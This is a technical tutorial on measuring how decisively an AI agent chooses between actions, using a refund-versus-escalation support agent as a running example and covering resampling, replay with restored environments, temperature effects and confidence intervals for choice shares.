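# Estimating how decisively an AI agent chooses from repeated runs

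## What it means for an agent to choose decisively

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, choosing an action such as a tool call, seeing the result, and choosing again until the task is over. It may act differently each time it faces the same situation. A researcher can estimate how strongly the agent favours one option over another by repeating the situation many times and counting how often it takes each action.

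Take a customer-support agent of the kind Hydari and Iqbal discuss in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why agents vary. It can look up orders, issue refunds and escalate cases to a human. A customer disputes a charge, the agent looks up the order, and it must now either refund the money or escalate the case. Suppose that in 20 runs from this point, it refunds 17 times and escalates three times.

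A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of actions and observed results in one attempt at a task. A decision point is a step at which the agent could take any of several distinct actions, such as the choice between refund and escalation. The prefix is everything in the run up to that step, from the system instructions to the result of the order lookup. The choice share of an option is the fraction of repeated draws in which the agent takes it, so refunding has a choice share of 0.85. Researchers can get these draws by resampling, which means drawing a new response from the same model at the same prefix. They can also use replay, which means restoring both the prefix and the environment, including the order database, and letting the agent continue with working tools.

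Decisiveness is how far the agent's choice probabilities at a decision point are from an even split, under stated sampling settings. The refund agent looks fairly decisive by this definition, though 20 draws leave a wide margin of error around 0.85. Two related terms apply to more than one step. Agreement is how similar several runs of the same task are, by a stated measure. The point of commitment is the last step at which choosing again measurably changes the outcome.

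Variation of this kind is common. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found that agents built on four different models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs on identical questions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a random process. At each turn, the agent draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the history so far, and the environment returns an observation that depends on the action. A choice share estimates the probability of one action at one turn.

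### Four quantities called confidence

It is tempting to read 17 out of 20 as "the agent is 85 percent confident". That phrase could refer to any of these:

- the probability that the agent chooses the refund;
- the probability that the refund is the correct choice;
- the confidence that the model states in words when someone asks for it;
- the strength of the agent's preference for refunds, meaning a leaning towards the option itself that holds up however the situation is presented.

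The 17 refunds give an estimate only of the probability that the agent chooses a refund. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, reserve the word "confidence" for the probability that a model's own answer is correct, and treat token probabilities, consistency across samples and verbal reports as possible signals of it. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely, but the four quantities do differ.

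An agent that makes the same mistake every time has a choice share of 1 and a probability of being correct of 0. If the support agent misreads the refund policy, it may refund an ineligible customer in 20 runs out of 20. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers to each question on a graduate-level multiple-choice test. When at least 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 model agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. In Mehta's experiments, agents behaved consistently but had a wrong majority answer on 5.5 to 10 percent of tasks, depending on the model.

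An agent can also be indecisive and still choose correctly. If refunding and escalating both settle a dispute, an agent that splits evenly between them could satisfy the customer every time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) treats the correctness of a single step in a long task as ill-defined because several actions may be right at once. It instead estimates the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given the history so far. Success of the whole attempt is usually the sensible meaning of "correct" for an agent's choice, and it makes correctness depend on what happens after the decision as well as on the decision itself.

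An agent's stated confidence can differ widely from its actual success rate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents which succeeded on 22 percent of tasks predicted success 77 percent of the time. These agents were badly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match observed frequencies. In Mehta's comparison, the self-ratings also barely ranked easy tasks above hard ones, which even a badly calibrated score might do. Their AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random success above a random failure, was between 0.48 and 0.55 for three models, where 0.5 is guessing.

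Stated confidence also doesn't reliably follow the model's own choice probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on a hard ten-option exam. The models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the probability they assigned to their answers. On easier tests, stated confidence was calibrated about as well as those probabilities, or better. The two can also change differently during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a pilot test of one small model in which, on 172 of 200 trivia questions, the likelihood of the answer rose but stated confidence did not.

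An option can also have a high choice share without the agent preferring it. If the support agent tends to pick whichever tool is listed first, and that is the refund tool, it will refund customers very consistently until someone reorders the list. Ding shuffled the answer options in the multiple-choice test and found that part of the apparent confidence came from their position. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar bias in a model that judged which of two circles was larger. By their fitted curve, the model would answer "below" on only about 12.5 percent of trials when the evidence favoured neither circle.

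The difference between preference and correctness is clearest when the rules oppose the preference. For example, an agent could favour refunds however the prompt is worded and its tools are ordered, even though company policy requires escalation. Preference also differs from stated confidence, which is about the outcome rather than how to reach it. An agent asked to repair a program may say it is 95 percent sure of success but have no preference between two patches that would both work.

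The quantities can still be related. Kumaran and colleagues found that, in simple visual tasks, a model's chosen answer was right more often when its internal scores favoured that answer more strongly, even among questions of equal difficulty. But according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier comparisons differed on whether stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among samples performed best, and the best performer can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

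### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, it computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and a decoder then picks a token, usually by a random draw. Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before softmax. The lower the temperature, the more probability the top-scoring token gets.

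When a choice hinges on one token and only two candidates matter, the arithmetic is short. Let D be the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for A and B just before it picks one, and let T be the temperature. Then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/T))

This is the logistic function of D/T. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for a temperature of 1. The table shows the probability of A for several logit differences.

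| Temperature | D = 0.5 | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

A logit difference of 2 thus gives a probability of 0.98, 0.88 or 0.73 at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively. Along the diagonal, differences of 1, 2 and 4 all give 0.88. Decisiveness therefore depends on both the model and its settings. If the refund agent's underlying probability is 0.85 at a temperature of 1, its logit difference is about 1.73. The same agent would refund in about 19 runs of 20 at a temperature of 0.5, and in about 14 at a temperature of 2.

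The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0 because it divides by the temperature, so software usually just takes the top-scoring token every time. The choice share is then 1 whether the logit difference is 0.01 or 10, so it shows which option leads but not by how much. Other settings, such as top-p sampling, can have the same effect. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.85, an option with probability 0.88 is the only one kept, and its rival with probability 0.12 never appears.

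Real agents complicate this in two ways. The name of a tool may span several tokens, in which case the choice depends on the first token that differs between the options. The more serious problem is that many agents write out reasoning before they act. By the time the agent names a tool, its reasoning may already have determined the choice, so the logit difference at that point can be large in every run even though the runs split 17 to 3. The choice probability at the prefix is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write, and no single logit difference determines it. Researchers with access to the model's internals have other options, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained on internal activations.

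Hydari and Iqbal note that economists use the same softmax formula, under the name multinomial logit, to model people's choice probabilities. The resemblance has encouraged attempts to infer preferences from choice shares with random utility models, but the formula alone does not show that a logit measures value.

### Why runs differ

Runs of the same agent differ mainly because of token sampling, numerical variation in the computers that serve the model, and changes in the environment.

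Token sampling produces the variation that a choice share is meant to capture. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run can in principle be repeated by fixing the generator's starting state, the model, the input and the numerical conditions. When a single token determines the choice, sampling is the only source of variation in an otherwise fixed system. A person who looks at the same picture twice gets two slightly different impressions, whereas, as Kumaran and colleagues point out, a deterministic model computes identical logits from identical inputs. Twenty draws therefore estimate one fixed probability. If the agent reasons before choosing, its reasoning can also differ from draw to draw.

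Numerical variation arises because computers round when they add, so the order of additions changes the last digits of a result. A server may change that order depending on how many requests it processes together, called the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts among 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large open model at a temperature of 0. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the computation so that its results did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The eight completions are little evidence of the probability the model assigns to "New York City", since the model does not sample from its probabilities at a temperature of 0.

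At ordinary temperatures, this noise matters most for undecided agents. Fu and colleagues ran four models 50 times in each of many hardware configurations. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This is because the slope of the logistic curve at a temperature of 1 is P(1 − P), so a small change in the logits moves a probability of 0.5 about thirteen times as far as a probability of 0.98. Small shifts can still add up over a long text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at a temperature of 0.

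The environment can change between runs for reasons unrelated to the model, as when a database gains a row, a web page disappears, or a tool times out. The software around the model may also retrieve different documents or assemble the prompt differently, and a provider may update the model. If the customer's refund window closes between the tenth run and the eleventh, the 17 refunds come from two situations and no longer estimate a single probability. Hydari and Iqbal advise freezing or recording such inputs, since otherwise a repeated run is a different experiment.

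### From voting to semantic entropy

Researchers first sampled language models repeatedly to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 separate chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They also noticed that the fraction of samples giving the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using that fraction to estimate uncertainty.

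Counting identical answers works for numbers but poorly for sentences, because a model can express one answer in many ways. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) therefore grouped sampled answers by meaning, putting two together when each implies the other in the context of the question. They added up the probabilities within each group and computed the entropy across groups, a measure of spread that is zero when all the probability falls on one meaning. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. The refund agent's split of 0.85 to 0.15 has an entropy of 0.42, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two options.

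Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method across 30 combinations of models and tasks. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. A variant that only counts samples, without access to probabilities, performed about as well. They note that the method detects wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, but misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

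For agents, the grouping problem is how to sort actions into options, and the choice share depends on the rule used. Two refund calls with different notes attached are the same choice for most purposes, but two refunds of different amounts may not be. Oh and colleagues consider consistency-based methods infeasible for long interactive tasks because they require generating so many complete runs. Repeating a single decision from a saved prefix takes much less computation.

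## How to run the same decision again

A researcher can repeat an agent's decision in four ways: resample one response without running any tools, edit the prefix and resample, re-run the whole task, or replay from a chosen step with the environment restored. AgentLens is a research tool that runs and records coding agents. Its documentation, *Resampling & Replay*, gives commands for all four methods and orders them from least resource-intensive to most thorough.

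| Procedure | What stays fixed | What it samples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample one response | The whole prefix | The next response | How often does the agent choose each action here? |
| Edit and resample | The prefix, apart from the edit | The next response to the edited prefix | Would the agent choose differently if it had seen something else? |
| Re-run the whole task | The task, starting files and settings | Complete runs | How much do attempts vary, and how often do they succeed? |
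| Replay from a step | The prefix and the environment at that step | Everything after the step | Where does the run lead from here? |

### Without running tools

To resample one response, the researcher resends the exact request that the model received at the decision point. For the refund agent, this request includes the conversation so far and the definitions of the agent's tools. The model names a tool but the software doesn't execute it, so it issues no refunds and every draw starts from the same state. AgentLens can only resend requests that it saved during the original run.

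The method stops after one response, so it can miss the decision when the agent tends to gather information first. If the agent searches the refund policy in 12 of 20 draws, those draws show only that it chose to search. The researcher has to let the tools run to find out what the agent would have done next.

Editing works the same way, except that the researcher changes the request before sending it, for example by changing the purchase date in the order lookup result to 90 days ago. AgentLens allows edits to tool results, the system prompt and the agent's earlier visible text. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five changes a researcher can make at a step: redraw the action, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or swap the model. Redrawing the action leaves the agent's situation unchanged, so it provides the baseline for the other four.

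### With working tools

A whole-task re-run starts again from the original instructions and files. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 500 programming tasks ten times under each of twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten passes through the 500 tasks solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of them than the worst.

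Re-running the task is a poor way to revisit a particular decision, because runs separate almost immediately. For one of the models, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found similarly early splits among clinical agents that repeated identical tasks. In three of its four conditions, the median run first differed at the first action.

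Re-running the whole task averages over many different prefixes. Suppose the support agent looks up the order first in 75 percent of runs and then gives a refund in 85 percent of those runs. In the other 25 percent, it asks the customer for a photo first and then gives a refund in 40 percent of those runs. Over all runs, it gives a refund about 74 percent of the time, which differs from its choice share at either decision point.

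Replay avoids this by starting every new run from the same step. The first action after that step should have the same distribution as in single-response resampling, and the rest of the run shows where each choice leads. Researchers use replay to find the step at which a run becomes committed.

AgentLens lists replay as the most thorough procedure, but replaying from a late step can cost less than re-running the task. In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) generated ten attempts at each programming problem, starting some of them partway through earlier attempts, and cut the average cost by up to 17.4 percent. Restoring the environment also takes time. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used branches from saved steps to train a coding agent. For each batch of 64 runs, creating the branches took about 36 seconds and running them took about 28 seconds.

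Branching experiments don't always estimate a choice share. Li and colleagues reject any draw that repeats the original action because they want to compare that action's outcome with an alternative's. Their branches show how well the alternatives turn out, but not how often the agent would choose them.

### How AgentLens replays a step

Suppose the order lookup was turn 4 and the choice between refund and escalation is turn 5. To replay turn 5, AgentLens takes these steps:

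1. It cuts the saved transcript after the agent's request for the lookup but before the result.
2. It makes a separate copy of the working files as they were at turn 5. The copy comes from a hidden repository in git, a version-control program, which tracked the files throughout the original run.
3. It sends the agent the recorded lookup result, so the agent has the same context as before and the lookup doesn't run again.
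4. The agent writes a new response and carries on with working tools.

Each replay has its own copy of the files, so several can run at once without changing the originals. The hidden repository has snapshots only from turns where AgentLens detected a file change, and the replay uses the latest snapshot at or before the chosen turn. The copy could therefore be missing a change that AgentLens failed to detect.

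The documentation labels replay experimental. AgentLens' *Changelog* (2026) describes an error in the first release that affected experiments with several linked sessions. When a researcher replayed a later session, the software reset the files to their state before the first session. The agent then found an empty notes file where it should have found notes from earlier sessions. Anyone looking only at the agent's choices could easily have mistaken the result for ordinary variation.

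### What a faithful replay restores

Li and colleagues' standard for restoring an environment from a saved state is that any fixed sequence of actions should produce the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. If the environment is deterministic, the resulting states should be identical.

Shah counts the system prompt, the tool definitions and the full message history as the model's side of the state from which the agent decides. Any hidden reasoning that the model carries forward also belongs there, and the model version and sampling settings must match those of the original run. In long runs, agent software often compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, so a replay that supplies the original messages gives the model a different prefix from the one it had when it decided. AgentLens records these compaction events as well as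 the requests.

The environment includes files, database rows, installed packages and running programs. One way to restore it is to repeat the recorded actions in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment. This can reproduce changes of any kind but is slow if the agent ran long tests. Ding and Zhang instead store the changes to the code at each step and reapply them. They repeat the actions only when the agent has changed something outside the code repository, for example by installing a package.

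File snapshots are faster but can be incomplete. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the workspace to a separate git repository between steps. Restoring a step brings back deleted files, reverses edits and removes files the agent created later, but only in the locations the system tracks. File snapshots also leave out running processes, such as a server or debugger the agent has started. *Planarian* (2026) and *DeltaBox* (2026) describe systems that save these processes along with the files. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's response, which hides most of the delay.

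Some checkpoints restore much less than this. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) classifies 12 checkpoint systems for agents by the main state they restore. Some restore the conversation and intermediate results, then run all later steps again, including the tool calls. If one of those steps issued a refund the first time, the refund is still in the order database when the agent resumes.

Even a well-restored environment can behave randomly. Li and colleagues checked for this by running the known correct solution to each task three times, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order. They discarded any task whose test results differed, which removed 6.8 percent of candidates from one collection and 9.4 percent from another. In the first collection, the unstable tests typically depended on the order of items in a set or on the time zone. They also froze the versions of downloadable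 packages and recorded responses to web requests. These recordings cover only requests that were made earlier, and an agent that takes a new path may make others.

### Hidden reasoning and fixed settings

Commercial providers often withhold a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the company's API, developers receive at most a summary, with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. They must send the encrypted copy back unchanged when they return a tool result. A researcher can therefore preserve the reasoning in a replay without being able to read it.

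Researchers can't edit the encrypted reasoning, because the interface rejects any altered version. This complicates experiments on the agent's visible text. If a researcher deletes the sentence in which the agent doubted that the customer was eligible, the same doubt may remain in the encrypted reasoning, so an unchanged choice is weak evidence that the sentence didn't matter.

Newer models allow fewer edits. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that, for this model, the interface checks whether anything before a block of reasoning, including the system prompt, the tools and earlier messages, has changed since the model wrote that block. A request that fails the check may or may not return an error. The check therefore limits edits to the system prompt, tool results and visible text, which AgentLens' documentation describes as freely editable. The most recent tool result comes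 after the last block of reasoning, so a researcher should still be able to edit the order lookup just before the refund decision. For new instructions, Anthropic recommends adding a message to the conversation instead of changing existing ones.

Swapping the model can also remove the old model's reasoning from the history, because the interface drops any reasoning the new model can't read and still processes the request. The agent then has both a different model and a shorter history, and either could cause a change in its choice.

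Many providers also fix the sampling settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, ignores temperature and top-p settings for Claude Opus 4.7. Amazon Web Services' *Extended thinking* lists changes to these settings as incompatible with reasoning. A researcher who asks for a temperature of 0 may therefore get ordinary random draws without warning. On such models, the choice share describes the agent only at the provider's settings, and researchers cannot measure how it changes with temperature.

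The effort setting also matters because it affects how much the model reasons. It defaults to medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Opus 5, so if a request doesn't set it, running that request on both models compares them at different levels of effort. Developers also can't force a tool call on Opus 5.5, so some draws at the refund decision may be plain messages to the customer, which need their own category in the count.

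### Side effects and shared state

Restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Services often refuse duplicate requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that restored agents produce different tool calls from the originals, so duplicate detection misses them. A replayed support agent might attach a new note to its refund request, and the payment service could then treat the request as a second refund.

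The usual solution is to replace tools that have real side effects with simulations or connect them to a test account. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools with reproducible results and leave such tools out of scope. But if a simulated refund tool always reports success, for example, the replays can't show what the agent would do after a failed payment.

Replays can also interfere with each other. Suppose 20 of them share one order database and the first issues a refund. In a later replay, the agent may check the order, find that the customer already has the money, and escalate the case. The split would then depend on the order of the replays, and the draws would no longer be independent. AgentLens prevents this for files in the working directory, but not for databases or services elsewhere. Each replay needs its own copy of anything the agent can change.

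### Why unchanged replays are needed

When a researcher edits the prefix and the agent acts differently, the edit may not be the reason, because an unchanged replay might also have differed from the original run. For example, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from a search agent's results, replaying from that step, and attributing any later difference to the missing document. That attribution is safe only if the agent would have repeated its original run with the document still there.

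For independent draws, the expected variation is easy to calculate. If an agent takes each option i with probability pᵢ, two draws from the same prefix match with probability

P(match) = Σ pᵢ²

The refund agent chooses one action with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.15, so a perfectly restored replay matches the original choice with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. About a quarter of such replays would differ from the original even without an edit. If the action differs in a quarter of replays after an edit, the edit may have had no effect. Edited replays need a control arm of unchanged replays run under the same conditions.

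*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) reports a study, with a control, of agents that switch models partway through a task. The agents repaired software using a model with either 4 billion or 14 billion parameters, both at a temperature of 0. In each experiment, one model first completed a full run. Gonuguntla then chose points 30 and 70 percent of the way through that run, repeated the recorded commands up to each point in a fresh container, and supplied the recorded history. From each point, one branch continued with the other model and a control branch continued with the original model.

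The table shows how often the first action after the earlier point differed from the original run.

| Original model | Control: same model continues | Other model continues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35.2% | 73.9% | 38.7 points |
| Large | 5.6% | 76.7% | 71.1 points |

The control branches show that nearly half of the 73.9 percent could have occurred with no swap. Without them, the two swaps would seem to have almost the same effect. The measure also compares the exact text of commands, so it counts two different commands as a change even if they do the same thing.

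Faulty restoration probably doesn't explain the control results. All but one of the 11,702 commands that Gonuguntla repeated returned the same exit code as before. An exit code mostly shows whether a command succeeded, so comparing the full output would have been a stronger check.

Numerical variation is the more likely cause. The server ran the two models in different compressed number formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the difference between 35.2 and 5.6 percent to these set-ups. But the models also differed, and if the small model was less decisive, the same amount of noise would have changed its actions more often, in line with the results of Fu and colleagues. The experiment can't separate these explanations because neither model ran in both formats.

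Shah recommends measuring the action-match rate, the share of replays that reproduce the original action, instead of assuming that a temperature of 0 guarantees a match. Gonuguntla's early control branches had rates of 64.8 and 94.4 percent. Shah observed exact replay from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. At ordinary temperatures, a low rate may mean that the agent is undecided, so it should be compared with the expected rate from the formula above.

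### Scoring new decisions against an old log

Testing a new model on a saved log, without running any tools, would use far fewer resources. The researcher would show the new model each recorded state, ask what it would do there, and score the answer. Gonuguntla calls this replay evaluation, although it doesn't restore or run an environment.

An agent's action determines what it sees next, which is a problem when replaying a log with a new model. Suppose the logged agent issued a refund and the new model would escalate instead. The next entry in the log confirms the refund, so from that entry on, the new model is responding to a situation that its own choice would have prevented.

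Gonuguntla measured how much of the log remained usable by counting the recorded actions that a branch repeated before it first differed. After an early switch from the small model to the large one, 3.2 percent of the remaining states were still valid, compared with 8.0 percent after an early switch in the other direction. After later switches, 34 to 39 percent were still valid. Even the small model's early control branches kept only 27.3 percent, so a log can be a poor guide to another run of the same model.

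Gonuguntla also tested a method that predicts the result of a switch from the new model's own logged run on the same task. It matched the outcome at least 96.6 percent of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. The switched agents solved a task three times, and the method predicted failure each time. It predicted success twice, and both attempts failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of these five cases. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the invalid states don't depend on how often the agents succeed.

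A single response to a logged prefix is a valid sample of the new model's choices at that prefix, but it doesn't show how often the new model would reach that prefix or what would happen afterwards.

### Checklist and signs of a faulty replay

Before counting choices, a researcher should:

- save the exact requests, including tool definitions, encrypted reasoning and any compacted history;
- record the model version, sampling settings, effort level and server set-up;
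- give every run its own files, database and accounts, and simulate any tool with lasting effects;
- repeat some recorded commands after restoring the environment and compare their full output with the original;
- mix unchanged replays in with the edited ones, so that both face the same server conditions, and report the action-match rate;
- decide in advance how to count plain messages, timeouts and crashes.

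Some faults leave recognisable signs:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Resampling and unchanged replay give clearly different shares for the next action | The replay has the wrong history, tools or settings |
| The agent finds empty notes or can't find files that it created | The files come from an earlier step |
| The agent finds that the customer already has a refund | An earlier replay changed a shared database |
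| Choices drift as more replays finish | Runs share state, or an outside service is changing |
| Reasoning disappears after an edit or a model swap | The provider dropped it or turned it off |
| Changing the temperature has no effect on an evenly split choice | The provider ignores the setting |
| Long responses are identical word for word at a temperature of 1 | A cache is returning a stored response |

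## Turning repeated choices into an estimate with error bars

Before counting an agent's choices, a researcher has to decide which actions count as the same choice. Suppose 12 of the support agent's 17 refunds were full refunds and five were half refunds, and the agent attached a differently worded note to each of its 20 calls. The table shows three ways to count these draws.

| Two actions match if they have | Counts | Share of leading option | Entropy | Pairwise agreement |
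|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool name | 17 refunds, 3 escalations | 0.85 | 0.61 bits | 0.73 |
| The same effect on the customer | 12 full refunds, 5 half refunds, 3 escalations | 0.60 | 1.35 bits | 0.42 |
| The same name and arguments | 20 different calls | 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 0 |

The agent looks decisive under the first rule and completely undecided under the last. A finer rule can split a group of matching actions but never merge two groups, so it can only lower the leading share or leave it unchanged. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes the same ordering for records of agents' tool calls, where two records that match in full detail also match on any summary of that detail.

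Matching by effect doesn't always fit this ordering, because tools with different names can do the same thing. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on evaluating coding agents that shares its name with the replay tool, treats searches with the programs grep and rg as potentially the same action.

The best matching rule depends on which part of the call shows what the agent chose. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated household where "go to" made up 41 to 60 percent of steps, so matching by name alone hides where the agent decided to go. In another environment, the agents called 173 to 227 different functions, so the names already separated most operations. Matching the arguments as well risked separating calls that differed only in minor settings.

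Other options fall in between. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compares the structure of calls, so the order of named arguments doesn't matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives partial credit by dividing the number of argument values that two calls share by the number of distinct values across both. Two refunds with the same order number and amount but different notes share two of four distinct values, so they score 0.5.

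Failed draws need their own category, as plain messages do. When Khatchadourian's software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's output, it recorded the last option on the task's list, and these defaults look the same as real choices in the logs. An agent that often produced unreadable output could therefore have looked consistent. Researchers should also choose the matching rule in advance, or they could pick whichever one gives the result they expect.

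### Four summaries of the same counts

Let n be the number of draws, k the number in which the agent took the option of interest, and nᵢ the number in which it took option i.

| Summary | Formula | 17 against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice share | k / n | 0.85 |
| Log-odds | ln(k / (n − k)) | 1.73 |
| Entropy | −Σ (nᵢ/n) log₂(nᵢ/n) | 0.61 bits |
| Pairwise agreement | Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1)) | 0.73 |

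The choice share is the easiest summary to interpret, and the right one for predicting how often the agent will refund customers in this situation.

Log-odds are more useful for studying what changes a choice. When a single token decides between two options at a temperature of 1, the log-odds estimate the logit difference. They also spread out shares near 0 and 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes them. The log-odds are infinite when every draw agrees, so researchers often add half a draw to each option's count before calculating them.

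Entropy can be computed for any number of options. The 0.61 bits here is the same quantity as the 0.42 given earlier, which used natural logarithms. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit.

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different draws, picked at random from the 20, match. Here, 139 of the 190 pairs match, so the agreement is 0.73. Applying the earlier formula for matching replays to the observed shares gives 0.745, because it also compares each draw with itself. Ma and colleagues prove that pairwise agreement is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true chance that two independent draws match. Its value in a single sample can look odd. At one point in the household simulation, five runs looked around and five walked to a counter, and the agreement was 0.44 rather than 0.5. Measuring agreement over whole runs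 raises further problems, such as how to line up runs of different lengths.

### Error bars for a share

The textbook 95 percent interval for a share p̂, also called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 17 of 20 it runs from 0.69 to 1.01, but a probability can't exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the observed share is accurate enough to use in calculating the margin of error, which is a poor assumption with 20 draws.

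The Wilson interval instead asks, for each possible true probability, whether the observed share would be surprisingly far from it. It keeps the probabilities for which the answer is no:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 17 of 20 draws, this gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.95. In log-odds, that is about 0.57 to 2.90, so the logit difference is still very uncertain after 20 draws.

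Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true probabilities. Even with 100 observations, the textbook 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse with fewer. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals performed well at every size. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For 17 of 20, it runs from 0.62 to 0.97. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut, which is to add two successes and two failures and then use the textbook formula. For the same 17 of 20, this gives 0.63 to 0.95.

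The textbook formula fails completely on unanimous results. *LatentMD* (2026) gives the example of 180 successes in 180 trials, where the textbook interval runs from 1 to 1. The lower end of the Wilson interval is then n/(n + 3.84), or 0.979. Smaller unanimous samples leave much more room for variation:

| Unanimous draws | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.84 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 |

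An agent that refunds the customer in ten runs out of ten could thus still escalate more than a quarter of the time.

Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size without approximation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one. At 95 percent confidence, this half-width is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for 20. Mehta notes that the bound is useless for three runs. With 20 runs, an observed share of 17 out of 20 gives a range of 0.55 to 1 for the true share. The range is this wide because the inequality allows for the largest variance a share could have, even when the observed share is far from 0.5.

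Mehta applies the bound to the score, which is the share of whichever answer turns out to be most common, but the proof covers only an answer fixed in advance. This makes no difference with two options, but when there are many, one can be the most common by luck.

### Why small samples look decisive

Suppose an agent is completely undecided between two options, like a fair coin. In three draws it will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The average share of the most common option is

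¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75

although the true probability of each option is 0.5. The bias shrinks slowly. The average is 0.62 for ten draws, 0.59 for 20 and 0.54 for 100. Entropy has the matching problem: three draws average 0.69 bits when the true value is 1. Pairwise agreement averages exactly 0.5, as it should.

Naming the option before sampling removes the bias from the choice share. If the researcher can't do that, they can use a small pilot batch to identify the leading option, then estimate its share from fresh draws.

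How often an agent is unanimous also depends heavily on the number of runs. In Khatchadourian's example, an agent that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 is unanimous in 73 percent of three-run tests but only 43 percent of eight-run tests. In Khatchadourian's experiments, models on local computers had eight runs per case and models from commercial providers had three, so the raw unanimity rates favour the commercial models.

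### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior distribution over the agent's true choice probability and updates it with the draws. With a uniform prior, k refunds in n draws give the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). For 17 refunds in 20 draws, this is Beta(18, 4), with a mean of 0.82 and a 95 percent interval of 0.64 to 0.95.

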